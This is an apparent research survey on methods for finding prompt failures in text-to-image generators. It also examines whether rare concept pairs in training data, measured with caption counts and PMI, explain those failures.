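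An evaluator can steer the writing step toward a new subject. The researchers added a line asking for examples about Pokémon Go, a game newer than both collections, and 66.9% of the resulting pairs succeeded. A line about drinks and containers would work the same way, but it would yield known types of failure in examples about cups and glasses.

Changing the encoder calls for a new search. For T5, the encoder in the generator DeepFloyd, GPT-4 named eight types of failure. Two of them, confusion over pronouns and over the time of day, did not affect CLIP. Some failures do carry over. Of 27 prompts from the paper's figures, about 70% also failed on DeepFloyd and on DALL-E 3. Those prompts were chosen because they had produced bad pictures on other generators, so a random sample would probably fail less often.

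### Comparing real and generated pictures

Other methods start from pictures, so they can catch faults that arise after the encoder. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 pictures with captions from LAION, a family of datasets scraped from the web. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all trained on data from LAION, each generated a new picture from every caption.

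The researchers then broke all the pictures down into visual concepts. A vision model called DINOv2 turned each picture into numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrote those numbers as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,000 entries, which the autoencoder had learned from photographs without any labels. For each concept k, the comparison is:

δ_k = 1 / (1 + e^−(g_k − r_k))

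Here g_k is the concept's average strength in the generated pictures, and r_k is its average strength in the real ones. A value of 0.5 means the two are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Wood-textured backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles (correlation 0.82), but Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. A pattern found on one generator is therefore likely to apply only partly to an unrelated one.

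Concepts that were rarer in the real pictures tended to show larger gaps, especially suppressed concepts. This fits the idea that generators draw unfamiliar things badly, but 10,000 pictures contain few examples of a rare concept, a limitation the authors acknowledge. The finding also covers only single concepts. Even if iced coke and tea cups are each common, a generator may still fail to combine them.

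A gap is not necessarily an error, either, because web captions leave a lot out and a generator can reasonably omit a bird feeder that the caption never mentioned. To check for real failures, the researchers turned two findings into stress tests. They had ChatGPT write 50 prompts about a suppressed concept, generated five images for each prompt, and reviewed the images by hand. Kandinsky generally failed to draw bird feeders, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to draw glossy DVD discs, while Kandinsky could. ChatGPT only had to write the prompts, because the researchers had already used images to identify which concepts to test.

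Naming the concepts is harder to automate. Each one has only a number until someone looks at the pictures that activate it most. The researchers showed GPT-4o a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heat map over the wood to mark the concept, but it described the ring. Longer explanations of the heat map didn't help. GPT-4o identified the wood only when the researchers blacked out everything else.

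### Comparing two generators

A second generator can serve as the standard of comparison instead of real pictures. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, a system that looks for things that one generator adds and another does not, and for the prompts that trigger them.

CompCon gives two image generators the same prompts. GPT-4o compares the images, arranged in one row per generator, and lists features that appear more often in the top row. CLIP then scores each feature across all the prompts, to separate those that show the difference from those that don't. GPT-4o describes what distinguishes the two groups of prompts and writes 25 new prompts that fit the description. The description's score is the share of these new prompts that show the difference again. The results go into the next round, and after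 several rounds CompCon returns the best-scoring description.

In this way it found that PixArt adds flames to prompts about strong emotions and wet streets to prompts about bleak cities, while SDXL-Lightning does not. Adding flames behind an opera singer is a tendency of the model and arguably not a mistake. The models also differed on prompts for run-down buildings, where SDXL-Lightning failed to follow the prompt and drew the buildings without visible decay.

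To measure accuracy, the researchers planted 60 known differences by using one generator for both sides and secretly adding a feature, such as neon colours, to the prompts on one side. They then mixed in pictures with no planted difference. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1. CompCon's first answer averaged 0.60 for the feature and 0.64 for the description of the prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.08 and 0.03 when it was given captions of 50 randomly chosen picture pairs and asked to find the difference in one go.

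Together with MultiMon's ablation, this result suggests that a language model needs evidence that a person or program has already sorted. GPT-4o had evidence in this test and still failed almost completely. Most of its examples contained no planted difference, and the captions came from a small model that often left out the relevant detail. In MultiMon, the search had already picked out 150 clear cases before GPT-4 received any input.

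### Tallying what appears in the pictures

A latent concept, like the glass that replaces the tea cup, should leave a simple trace: something nobody asked for keeps turning up. Concept2Concept, from Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, counts such things. An object detector lists what it finds in each picture, and the program computes how often each item appears:

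P(c) = pictures containing c / all pictures

It does the same for two items together, P(c, c′). When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the pictures contained a wheelchair, which the prompt does not mention.

The wheelchair is an addition, since it pushes out nothing that the prompt named. To detect a replacement, an evaluator also needs the joint count. Suppose a generator draws "a tea cup of iced coke" 100 times, and the detector finds a glass in 90 pictures, a tea cup in 12 and both in 4. These numbers are invented, but the calculation uses lift, one of the measures in the paper:

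lift = P(glass, tea cup) / (P(glass) × P(tea cup)) = 0.04 / (0.90 × 0.12) ≈ 0.37

A lift of 1 would mean that the cup and the glass appear together as often as chance predicts. At 0.37, they appear together much less often than that, as expected if the glass is replacing the cup. If the cup were simply being omitted, no single object would regularly appear in its place. The evaluator could then run "iced coke" alone. If most of those pictures also contain a glass, the mention of the drink is probably causing it to appear.

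Abdel Magid and colleagues' counts exposed some substitutions, although they did not run this test. They examined a public set of pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn from the category names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Dreadlocks kept appearing alongside beanies, masks and skis. They followed this up and found that "ski" had produced people and no skis, "redbone" had produced people instead of a breed of hound, and "turnstile" had produced a band of that name. "Turnstile" is ambiguous, so the generator may have drawn a legitimate meaning that the prompt's writer didn't intend.

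The counts depend on the detector. A detector that labels every drinking vessel "cup" would hide the coke failure. The researchers tried five detectors on the same pictures and got clearly different lists. Their preferred detector, Florence-2, first writes a caption and then locates the things the caption mentions, so an object missing from its list may still be in the picture.

### Cost, access and blind spots

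An evaluator could also skip the search for clues and test everything. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, came close to this by combining 758 things with up to two of 437 attributes such as colour, material or action. They tested 439,467 combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 25 images each, about 11 million in total, and recorded 247,430 failures, meaning combinations with a success rate below 80%. They saved work by not extending combinations that had already failed. They also trained a small model to predict which combinations would fail, and using it they found the first 10,000 failures at the deepest level in about 12,500 tests.

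Their method would still miss the tea cup, because each prompt contains only one object and a language model removed implausible combinations at the start. It did find a similar failure within those limits, when SDXL Turbo was asked for a paper helicopter and drew a paper aeroplane.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMon, Tong and colleagues | The text encoder and a large set of captions | No images during the search | Faults that arise after encoding |
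| Sparse autoencoder, Bohacek and colleagues | Generated images and real captioned pictures | About 26 GPU-hours per generator, once the dictionary exists | Concepts the vision model represents poorly |
| CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues | Images from two generators | About $0.50, plus $0.02 per feature and round, for GPT-4o | Faults that both generators share |
| Concept2Concept, Abdel Magid and colleagues | Images and an object detector | 100 images per prompt in the disability test | Objects the detector confuses |
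| FailureAtlas, Chen and colleagues | Images and a judge model | About 11 million images for one generator | Combinations of two objects |

MultiMon cannot be used on most commercial products because their text encoders are not public. The other four methods need only images, although most evaluators could not afford to buy 11 million of them. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran their counts on ten images from ChatGPT, which is enough to notice a wheelchair in every image but not to measure anything subtler.

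All five methods also depend on their supply of prompts. The captions in MS-COCO and LAION mostly describe ordinary scenes, so searching them will rarely turn up iced coke in a tea cup, however good the analysis is. To find such failures, an evaluator still needs a person or a language model to guess unusual pairs. The evaluator can then use the counts to see which guesses led to the same substitution, and have the language model look for a pattern in those guesses.

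## Checking that a proposed pair is rare in the training data

A person or language model that proposes an unusual pair is guessing about the generator's training images. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sushi and New York City as an example of a pair that is almost absent from training data, but they report no count for this pair or any other. The example could easily be wrong, because New York has many sushi restaurants and customers post photos of the food.

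They could have checked whether a pair was rare by using a program to search the captions in the English part of LAION, which they had already looked through to help find their first failing pairs. Midjourney's training data is secret, so a LAION count would have been indirect evidence, but it would have exposed a plainly common pair.

Counts would also test the usual explanation for the glass of coke. The generator may draw tea cups badly if they are scarce in the training data. If coke in tea cups is common there, something else must explain the failure.

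### Counting one concept at a time

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five public collections of captioned pictures. The largest, LAION-400M, has about 400 million pictures. They were testing the claim that models such as CLIP can recognise things absent from their training data, an ability known as "zero-shot". They took the concepts from 27 existing tests of image recognition, search and generation. Most are objects and animals, but some are scenes, such as an abbey, or activities, such as brushing teeth.

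1. Index the captions. A program picks out the nouns, reduces each to its dictionary form ("cups" becomes "cup"), and records which captions contain it. For a concept of several words, it looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that are on every list.
2. Tag the images. RAM++, a model that checks a picture against a fixed list of concepts, goes through the pictures themselves. GPT-4 wrote a description of each concept, which helps RAM++ with synonyms and broader categories.
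3. Intersect the two lists. This leaves the examples in which the caption names the concept and the picture shows it.

An evaluator can count a pair in the same way, by intersecting the lists for its two words. But looking up the words separately counts "a cup of green tea" as a tea cup and misses "teacup". For a short list of pairs, searching for exact phrases and their variants is more reliable.

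In the image step, RAM++ gives each concept a probability, and the researchers tried cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They chose 0.7 because the lower ones let in pictures that did not match, and they accepted that they would lose some real examples. That is reasonable for comparing common concepts with scarce ones, but it biases a check that a pair is nearly absent, because every missed example makes the pair look rarer than it is.

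Udandarao and colleagues don't trust their counts of zero, so they left concepts with that count out of the main plots and included them in an appendix. The table below gives the recognition accuracy, in percent, of two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on a collection of 3 million pictures (CC-3M) and the other on LAION-400M.

| Training examples found | CC-3M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
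| 0 | 4.3 | 51.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 12.0 | 52.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 17.2 | 57.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27.5 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 39.2 | 70.7 |

In the small collection, a count of zero seems to mean that the concept is absent. The model trained on LAION-400M did as well on concepts with no examples found as on those with up to ten, and two other models trained on that collection did slightly better on the concepts with none. The counting method probably missed some examples. The model may also recognise some unfamiliar things from similar ones. Either way, a count of zero in a collection this large is weak evidence that something is absent.

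### What frequency predicts

The rest of the table shows the paper's main finding. Accuracy rises by a few points each time the number of examples grows tenfold, which is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ α + β · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants for a given model and test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data on the concept adds the same number of points. The steps in the table are unequal, so the formula describes only a general trend.

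The researchers checked whether the trend arose only because common concepts have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They examined a model trained on the 150 million pictures left after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures were removed. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

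More than two-thirds of the concepts were very scarce relative to the size of the collections. The researchers made a test called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the least frequent ones. (They say they removed concepts with a count of zero, but their statistics still list three such concepts.) Many are obscure birds, snakes and aircraft, but the list also includes the ladle, the letter opener and eggnog. Zhao and colleagues wanted pairs of "very common" things, and most people would accept a ladle as one. If a generator fails to draw a ladle in a jewellery box, the reason may simply be that ladles are rare in its training data.

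All of this evidence concerns recognition, and the evidence for image generators is weaker. Udandarao and colleagues compared 24 generators on eight sets of prompts, but their main plot uses aesthetic scores, which estimate how attractive a picture is. An attractive picture of a glass of coke would score well even if it didn't match the prompt. They also plotted human ratings collected by other researchers and automatic scores for how well each picture matches its prompt, but they acknowledge that the trends in the human ratings were inconsistent.

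In a small study of their own, they then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate headshots of 360 public figures, and six participants compared the results with reference photographs. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in captions. This study does measure prompt fidelity, but for a special kind of prompt. A generator cannot infer an unknown person's face from the name, whereas it could in principle draw coke in a tea cup from what it has learned about coke and cups separately.

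### Comparing a pair with chance

Two things may seldom appear together because people keep them apart, or only because one of them is scarce. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of lift, which the previous section used for objects in pictures, and here it applies to words in captions:

PMI(a, b) = log( N · n(a, b) / (n(a) · n(b)) )

N is the number of captions, n(a) and n(b) are the numbers of captions that contain each word, and n(a, b) is the number that contain both. If the two words occurred independently, about n(a) · n(b) / N captions would contain both. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when n(a, b) equals that value and negative when n(a, b) is lower.

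Suppose that a collection has 400 million captions, with "coke" in 200,000 and "tea cup" in 100,000. These numbers are invented. By chance the two should meet in

200,000 × 100,000 / 400,000,000 = 50 captions.

If they appear together in only 5, the PMI is ln(5/50), or about −2.3. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large shortfall, so even this small count is good evidence that the pair is unusually rare.

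Suppose two rarer words appear independently, one in 1 of every 2,000 captions and the other in 1 of every 10,000. In a million captions, the expected number containing both is 0.05. A count of zero would be expected anyway, so it gives almost no information about the pair. A single caption containing both would give a PMI of ln(1/0.05), or about 3, which would make the words look closely linked.

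The table shows how much a zero is worth in a collection of this size, treating chance meetings as independent events.

| Captions with the first word | Captions with the second | Expected together | Probability of none by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 50 | Practically zero |
| 35,000 | 35,000 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

An evaluator should work out the expected number before looking at the actual one. If the expected number is below about 3, the collection is too small to show that the pair is rare.

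Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated PMI for word pairs in LAION-400M, for experiments that a later section covers. To reduce noise, they kept only words that occurred more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718 words. Most pairs of words near that cutoff would still never appear in the same caption, by chance alone, as the third row shows.

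A zero also has no logarithm. Qu and Xie avoid this by smoothing, adding 1 to every pair count and 10,000 to every single-word count. If we apply those additions to the formula above and leave N unchanged, two words with 10,000 captions each now count as having 20,000, so chance predicts one caption containing both. If they never appear together, their pair count becomes 1, so their PMI is zero and the pair no longer looks rare. If "coke" and "tea cup" never appeared together, their PMI would still be about −4.1. With smoothing, informative zeros therefore still make a pair look rare, but most other zeros don't.

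The paper's printed formula divides by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions. This shifts every PMI by the same amount, so the ranking of pairs doesn't change, but a PMI of zero no longer means that two words appear together as often as chance would predict. Anyone comparing PMI values from different papers has to check whether the formulas differ in this way.

PMI also doesn't show how many examples of a pair the training data contains. If "coke" and "tea cup" were each twenty times as common as in the example, chance would predict 20,000 co-occurrences, and 2,000 actual ones would again give a PMI of −2.3. But a generator has far more to learn from with 2,000 examples than with five, so an evaluator should report the co-occurrence count along with the PMI.

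A pair can also be rare and still appear more often than chance predicts, because words on the same topic tend to appear in the same captions. This is probably true of words for drinks and drinking vessels, even when people rarely combine the two in question. For the coke failure, the more relevant comparison is between how often coke appears with a glass and how often it appears with a tea cup, since the theory is that the first pairing is far more common.

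Finally, Qu and Xie treat each word as a separate concept, whereas "iced coke" and "tea cup" have two words each. They mention a version of the formula for longer lists, which divides the probability of finding all the words together by the product of their separate probabilities, but it would mislead here. Suppose "tea" and "cup" appear together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and "iced" and "coke" 50 times as often, but the two phrases appear together only a tenth as often as chance predicts. The combined ratio is 100 × 50 / 10 = 500, which looks like a strong association. It is better to treat each phrase as one unit and apply the ordinary formula.

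### What a count misses

The simplest problem is synonyms. A search for "iced coke" misses "Coca-Cola with ice" and captions in other languages. A language model can help by listing variants for the evaluator to search. Words with more than one meaning cause the opposite error. "Coke" is also a fuel, so captions that mention its use in steelmaking inflate the count for the drink.

A caption can also name two things that the picture doesn't show together. A shop might write "tea cups, mugs and coke glasses" under a photograph of a mug. Udandarao and colleagues measured how often captions don't match their pictures by comparing the concepts in each caption with those RAM++ found in its picture. They called an example misaligned if its caption and picture had no concept in common. They also checked 200 examples by hand in four of the collections.

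| Collection | Misaligned, automatic (%) | Misaligned, by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3 | Not checked |
| CC-3M | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| CC-12M | 17.3 | 14.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5 | 40.5 |

The two methods agree fairly well. They agree least on YFCC-15M because its captions come from Flickr users, who often write about the occasion rather than what is in the photograph. They agree most on LAION-400M, presumably because its makers used CLIP to discard pictures that did not seem to match their captions. That filter may also have removed some unusual combinations that CLIP failed to recognise.

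Even the low figure for LAION-400M is too optimistic for pairs, because this definition requires a caption and its image to share only one concept. A caption about coke in a tea cup would pass with a picture of coke in a glass, since both contain coke.

Captions can also leave out things that the picture shows, which is a particular problem for latent concepts. People who post a photograph of iced coke have little reason to write that it is in a glass. A caption search could therefore find few examples of coke with a glass even if nearly every picture has one. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they have not validated using caption words as a stand-in for what pictures show. To test the theory about the glass, an evaluator has to examine the training pictures.

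Duplicate images can also inflate pair counts. Five captions that contain both words may all come from one product photograph on five shopping sites. Other researchers removed duplicates and near-duplicates from LAION-400M, which left only 200 million pictures, and Udandarao and colleagues used this smaller version in their similarity check. Pair counts also ignore who does what to whom. Checking that requires counting subject, verb and object together, which the next section covers.

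Some developers have a model write new captions before training, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3, so the original web captions no longer show which words were paired with which pictures in training. A machine-written caption is more likely to mention the glass. Many developers do not disclose their data at all.

An open collection can partly stand in for a secret one. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four of their collections were correlated (0.63 to 0.97), despite large differences in size and selection. Qu and Xie found that PMI computed from LAION-400M predicted the accuracy of a system built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret. But LAION-400M correlated less strongly with the other three collections (0.63 to 0.76) than they did with each other, and all these correlations are for single concepts, not pairs. Coke and tea cups could each be as common in one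 collection as in another, yet appear together more often in one of them.

LAION withdrew its five-billion-picture collection in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it contained links to child sexual abuse images, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. A published count should therefore name the version it comes from. Udandarao and colleagues released more than 300 gigabytes of their own data, which can save other evaluators some of the work of counting single concepts.

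### Asking a language model what is rare

Counting how often a pair appears in the training data takes effort, so many researchers ask a language model whether the pair is rare. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rare-to-Frequent*, both for a repair method and for RareBench, a test set that later papers have adopted.

The repair works during image generation. GPT-4o looks for a rare combination in the prompt and supplies a more familiar one, such as "a hairy animal" for "a hairy frog". The generator alternates between the two prompts at first, then finishes with the original. GPT-4o also rates how much fine detail the odd feature needs, and this rating determines how long the alternation lasts. In a 50-step run, the alternation stops after about 5 steps for a rough shape and about 40 for something like hair.

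Park and colleagues define a rare concept as one whose probability in the training data is close to zero and far below that of a frequent concept. They support the method with a simplified model in which a picture is just two numbers, one for the attribute and one for the object. Correct pictures of the rare concept form a bell curve with a width of 1 in each direction. The generator has the right centre but, for lack of examples, a much larger width σ for the attribute. It knows the frequent concept perfectly, but that concept's centre is a distance d away. The researchers prove that some mixture of the two is closer to the correct curve than the rare prompt alone if

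σ ≥ 1 + √(d² + 0.2)

In Park and colleagues' illustration, σ is 20 and d is 10, so the condition holds. Giving the rare prompt a weight of 0.8 reduces the distance from the correct curve from 19 to about 2.3. This explains why the method could work when rarity makes a generator very uncertain, but it doesn't show how to decide which prompts are rare, and they relied on GPT for that.

RareBench has 320 prompts in eight groups of 40. Five groups describe a single object with an odd property, shape, texture, action or mixture of these, such as "a banana-shaped apple" or "a yawning crab". The other three describe several objects. The researchers gave GPT-4o an attribute and asked for objects that rarely occur with it or are "almost impossible to appear in reality". People then selected the rarest and most interesting suggestions. People also supplied the prompts for the two most complex groups.

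To check the result, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each prompt contained concepts that exist "infrequently or not in the real world", and allowed only yes or no as an answer. They did the same for two older test sets.

| Test set | Prompts | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | 320 | 98.1 |
| DVMP | 200 | 62.0 |
| T2I-CompBench | 2,400 | 17.4 |

The question is about the real world, but generators learn from pictures, including cartoons, toys and advertisements. RareBench's odd actions include smiling and dancing, which cartoon animals often do. An object can also be common in reality but scarce in pictures, as the ladle seems to be. GPT-4o had proposed most of the prompts in response to nearly the same question, so GPT-4's agreement mainly shows that the two models classify similar things as strange.

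The label may still capture something useful. Park and colleagues point out that their method helped most on RareBench, the test set with the most "yes" answers. It beat the best competitor in each group by 3.1 to 28.1 points out of 100 on RareBench, compared with 2.7 to 5.5 on DVMP and 0.1 to 3.6 on T2I-CompBench. However, the three sets differ in many other ways, and on some parts of T2I-CompBench the base generator, Stable Diffusion 3, already scored above 90, which leaves little room for improvement. DVMP would be the best set for a proper check because its prompts combine 38 objects with 26 attributes at random, so they probably range from common to very rare.

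### The flower-patterned animals

One experiment in *Rare-to-Frequent* does use real counts. Park and colleagues chose animals at random from ImageNet's categories, had Stable Diffusion 3 draw a flower-patterned version of each, and plotted picture quality against how often the animal appears in LAION-400M. Quality was lower for animals that appear less often. They describe this as the generator struggling more as "the concept composition becomes rarer".

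The horizontal axis, though, shows the frequency of the animal, not of the pair. The findings of Udandarao and colleagues give some reason to expect that Stable Diffusion 3 might draw the less frequent animals badly even without flowers, in which case the plot would look much the same. Adding plain pictures of each animal as a control and a count of captions that mention the animal with a flower pattern would separate the effect of a rare animal from that of a rare pair.

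In a second part of the experiment, the generator started with "a flower-patterned bear", which it draws easily as a kind of soft toy, and then switched to the intended animal. This improved quality markedly. A generator that had not learned what the animal looks like could not have gained much from the switch, so at least some of the difficulty probably comes from combining the animal with the pattern. The improvement is evidence of what the generator can draw, but it does not show that the combination is rarer for one animal than for another. Stable Diffusion 3's training data is also undisclosed, so even the counts for the animals are approximate.

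### Plausible is not the same as frequent

A language model's predictions of which things go together might still match the training data closely enough to be useful. *Rare-to-Frequent* includes a small, relevant test. For prompts such as "a bearded apple", it counts which words follow the attribute in LAION-400M captions. These are the five most common words after "bearded".

| Next word | Captions |
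|---|---|
| man | 8,772 |
| dragon | 5,996 |
| collie | 3,573 |
| iris | 2,153 |
| dragons | 1,087 |

Park and colleagues note that the counts differ from what common sense suggests. Men come first, but the other four entries total 12,809, well above the count for men. A bearded dragon is a lizard, a bearded collie is a dog and a bearded iris is a flower. Someone relying on common sense might well list a bearded lizard or a bearded flower as rare. The caption counts can also mislead, because the "beard" of an iris is a strip of hairs on its petals and would not help a generator draw a beard on an apple. The method also counts only the word after "bearded", so it misses phrases such as "man with a beard".

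The researchers then tried these counts in their repair method. The figures are GPT-4o's scores, out of 100, for RareBench's group of odd properties.

| Source of the familiar concept | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 3 alone) | 49.4 |
| Most frequent next word in LAION-400M | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o, shown the 20 most frequent next words | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 89.4 |

GPT-4o did best without the counts. Park and colleagues suggest that LAION's captions are poor and that newer generators learn from different ones. But the experiment tested the choice of stand-ins, so it doesn't show that a language model is a better guide to rarity than a caption search. A good stand-in for a bearded apple has to be familiar and also resemble an apple, and "bearded man" is only familiar. The differences among the three repairs are also small for a test of 40 prompts.

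Counts for one adjective cannot settle the general question. The answer matters beyond RareBench because Li and colleagues relied on DeepSeek's estimates in the same way. A direct test would have the language model rank a few hundred pairs of well-represented things by how often they appear together in captioned web pictures, then compare the ranking with actual counts. The wording of the question matters because the model may answer differently when asked about pictures than when asked about reality.

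### How the label spread

As other researchers adopted RareBench, they began to describe GPT's judgments about what is rare in reality as judgments about what is rare in the training data. Park and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4o describes rare concepts as "not commonly found in reality". Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025), describing the same method in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost*, write that the language model orders prompts by their estimated probability "in the dataset". GPT-4o had access to a dataset only in the side experiment with next words.

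Three methods from 2026 use RareBench and continue in this way. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that rare concepts have an "extremely low frequency" in training data, citing *Rare-to-Frequent*. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficult attributes as uncommon or absent in the data. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most precise, defining "compositional rarity" as when a model has learned the individual parts well but their combination has a probability near zero in the training data. This is the right definition for noun pairs too. A prompt meets it only if the parts are common and the pair is rare, and GPT-4's yes or no answers don't establish either condition.

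The methods may be good even if the prompts are not rare, because a generator that draws more of them correctly has improved at drawing strange things. Lee and colleagues report an average RareBench score, as judged by GPT-4o, of 61.5 for Stable Diffusion 3 alone, 75.7 with the method of Park and colleagues, and 83.1 with their own. But whether the prompts are rare matters when researchers explain the failures, because their explanations are claims about what the training data contains. Ni and colleagues attribute the failures to frequent combinations overpowering rare ones, and Jiang and colleagues attribute them to a bias toward common knowledge that the generator acquired in training.

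RareBench cannot test such claims as it stands, because almost all its prompts have the same label. Counts would show how rare each combination is. Most of the single-object prompts combine one attribute with one object, and Park and colleagues have already extracted next-word counts for some of the attributes. Someone could count each attribute, object and combination in LAION-400M, exclude the prompts whose attribute and object would be expected to appear together too few times by chance to judge, and check whether the generators' scores on the rest fall as the combinations become rarer.

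## Whether rare combinations are the ones that fail

The usual explanation for the glass of coke makes two claims. The first is that the generator had few pictures of coke in a tea cup to learn from, and the second is that it had so many of coke in a glass that it defaults to the glass. Recent papers tend to merge the two. Ni and colleagues, for example, argue that when a combination is scarce, the common form of an object suppresses the rare attribute, so a dolphin with thorns comes out as an ordinary dolphin.

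A pair can be rare without having a strong rival, though. Few people put gravel in a tea cup, but gravel has no usual container that could replace the cup. A pair can also fail because the generator draws one of the two things badly. That leaves three explanations to separate:

- Unfamiliar combination: the generator can draw both things, but has had too few examples of them together.
- Competing association: one of the things brings along a familiar companion, which displaces the other.
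- Unfamiliar member: the generator draws one of the things badly in any company, or at least in the role the prompt gives it.

Different causes of failure call for different tests. If unfamiliar combinations cause most failures, an evaluator can find good test pairs by counting the captions that mention both things. If competing associations do, it makes more sense to look for things that usually appear with one particular companion. If one of the two things is itself unfamiliar, an evaluator learns little from the failure about how the generator combines things. There is some reason to take that last possibility seriously, since recognition accuracy rises with a concept's frequency and the sparse-autoencoder study found larger gaps for rare concepts. It could also explain part of the trouble with the flower-patterned animals.

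### Counting who does what to whom

Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested these ideas against real training data. They studied triads of a subject, a verb and an object, such as a dog chasing a ball. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the generator because its training captions are public. A parsing program extracted triads from roughly 10% of about 1.3 billion captions. The researchers then sampled triads of common words at different frequencies and kept those that a person could draw both as written and with the subject and object swapped.

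This gave them 769 triads. Stable Diffusion drew one picture of each, from a prompt such as "A photograph of a dog chasing a ball". Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. A regression then estimated the effect of each frequency with the others held constant:

rating ≈ c + b₁ · log₁₀(n_requested + 1) + b₂ · log₁₀(n_reversed + 1) + word terms

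n_requested is the count for the triad in the prompt, and n_reversed is the count for the same triad with subject and object swapped. The word terms measure how often each word appears elsewhere as a subject, verb or object. Each number below is the change in rating associated with a tenfold increase in frequency. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Frequency of | Reverse absent from captions | Requested triad absent | Both present, common order requested | Both present, rare order requested |
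|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested triad | +0.31 | – | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Reversed triad | – | −0.06* | −0.40 | −0.11* |
| Subject word in the object role | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.04* |
| Object word in the subject role | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

The first column is good evidence that unfamiliar combinations fail more often. An effect of +0.31 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 26 prompts whose triads appeared more than 100 times, 18 averaged at least 0.75, which the researchers counted as a success. But the correlation between frequency and rating was 0.42, so frequency accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings.

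Some triads with at most ten captions still came out well. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that similar triads may have helped. For example, many pictures of a dog biting a bone might teach the generator to draw a hound chewing a stick. Some frequent triads also failed, but in a different way from the rare ones. Five of six failed pictures of rare triads showed only the subject or only the object. Six failed pictures of frequent triads all showed the subject, and four showed the object, but only two showed the right action. The others seemed to show a more common action.

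The second column is less favorable to the idea that a strong association displaces the request. If "astronaut riding a horse" displaces "horse riding an astronaut", generators should do worse on an absent triad the more common its reverse is, but the effect was only −0.06 (p = 0.38). The role of the subject word mattered more. "Ball chasing a dog" seems to fail largely because balls usually have things done to them, regardless of how many captions describe dogs chasing balls. This is a version of the unfamiliar-member explanation, in which the generator has learned to draw the thing but not in that role.

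The result doesn't rule out crowding. A p-value of 0.38 is compatible with an effect anywhere from about −0.19 to +0.07, and ratings of absent triads were already so low (median 0.25) that a strong rival could not lower them much further. The reverse frequency did have a large effect (−0.40) when both orders were present and the prompt described the common one. Crowding predicts the opposite, because the rival in those cases is the rarer version. According to the paper's abstract, frequent triads make their reverses harder to draw, but its discussion reports no strong evidence that a horse riding an astronaut fails for this reason.

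The researchers also tested whether the common order takes over when the prompt asks for the rare one. They showed raters pictures generated from the rare-order prompt, paired with the common-order prompt. If the common order takes over, the pictures should match the common-order prompt better the more frequent that order is. The effect was +0.04 (p = 0.53).

The counts are rough. When the researchers examined 100 parsed captions by hand, 36 should not have yielded a triad, and only 39 clearly contained one. Of 100 captions from which the program extracted nothing, five contained a triad. If that rate holds for all 1.2 billion such captions, the program missed about 60 million triads, compared with the 134 million it extracted, many of them wrong. A closer search for four frequent triads changed their counts by at most a factor of 2.3, which matters little on a logarithmic scale, and a search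 for four absent ones found no examples. The regression also treats the five ratings of each picture as independent. When the researchers averaged them, the +0.14 in the last column was no longer significant (p = 0.23).

Frequency may not be the cause, either. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that whatever makes a triad common could affect the picture in other ways. An action that is easy to show in a still photograph will probably appear in more captions and be easier to draw.

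*Training Priors* is about actions, and the glass of coke example involves no action. For noun pairs, *DOS* reports that objects that usually have different backgrounds appeared together in captions significantly less often than objects with similar backgrounds, and it attributes generation failures partly to this. But two different backgrounds are hard to fit into one picture no matter how many captions mention both objects, so the lower counts may not be the reason.

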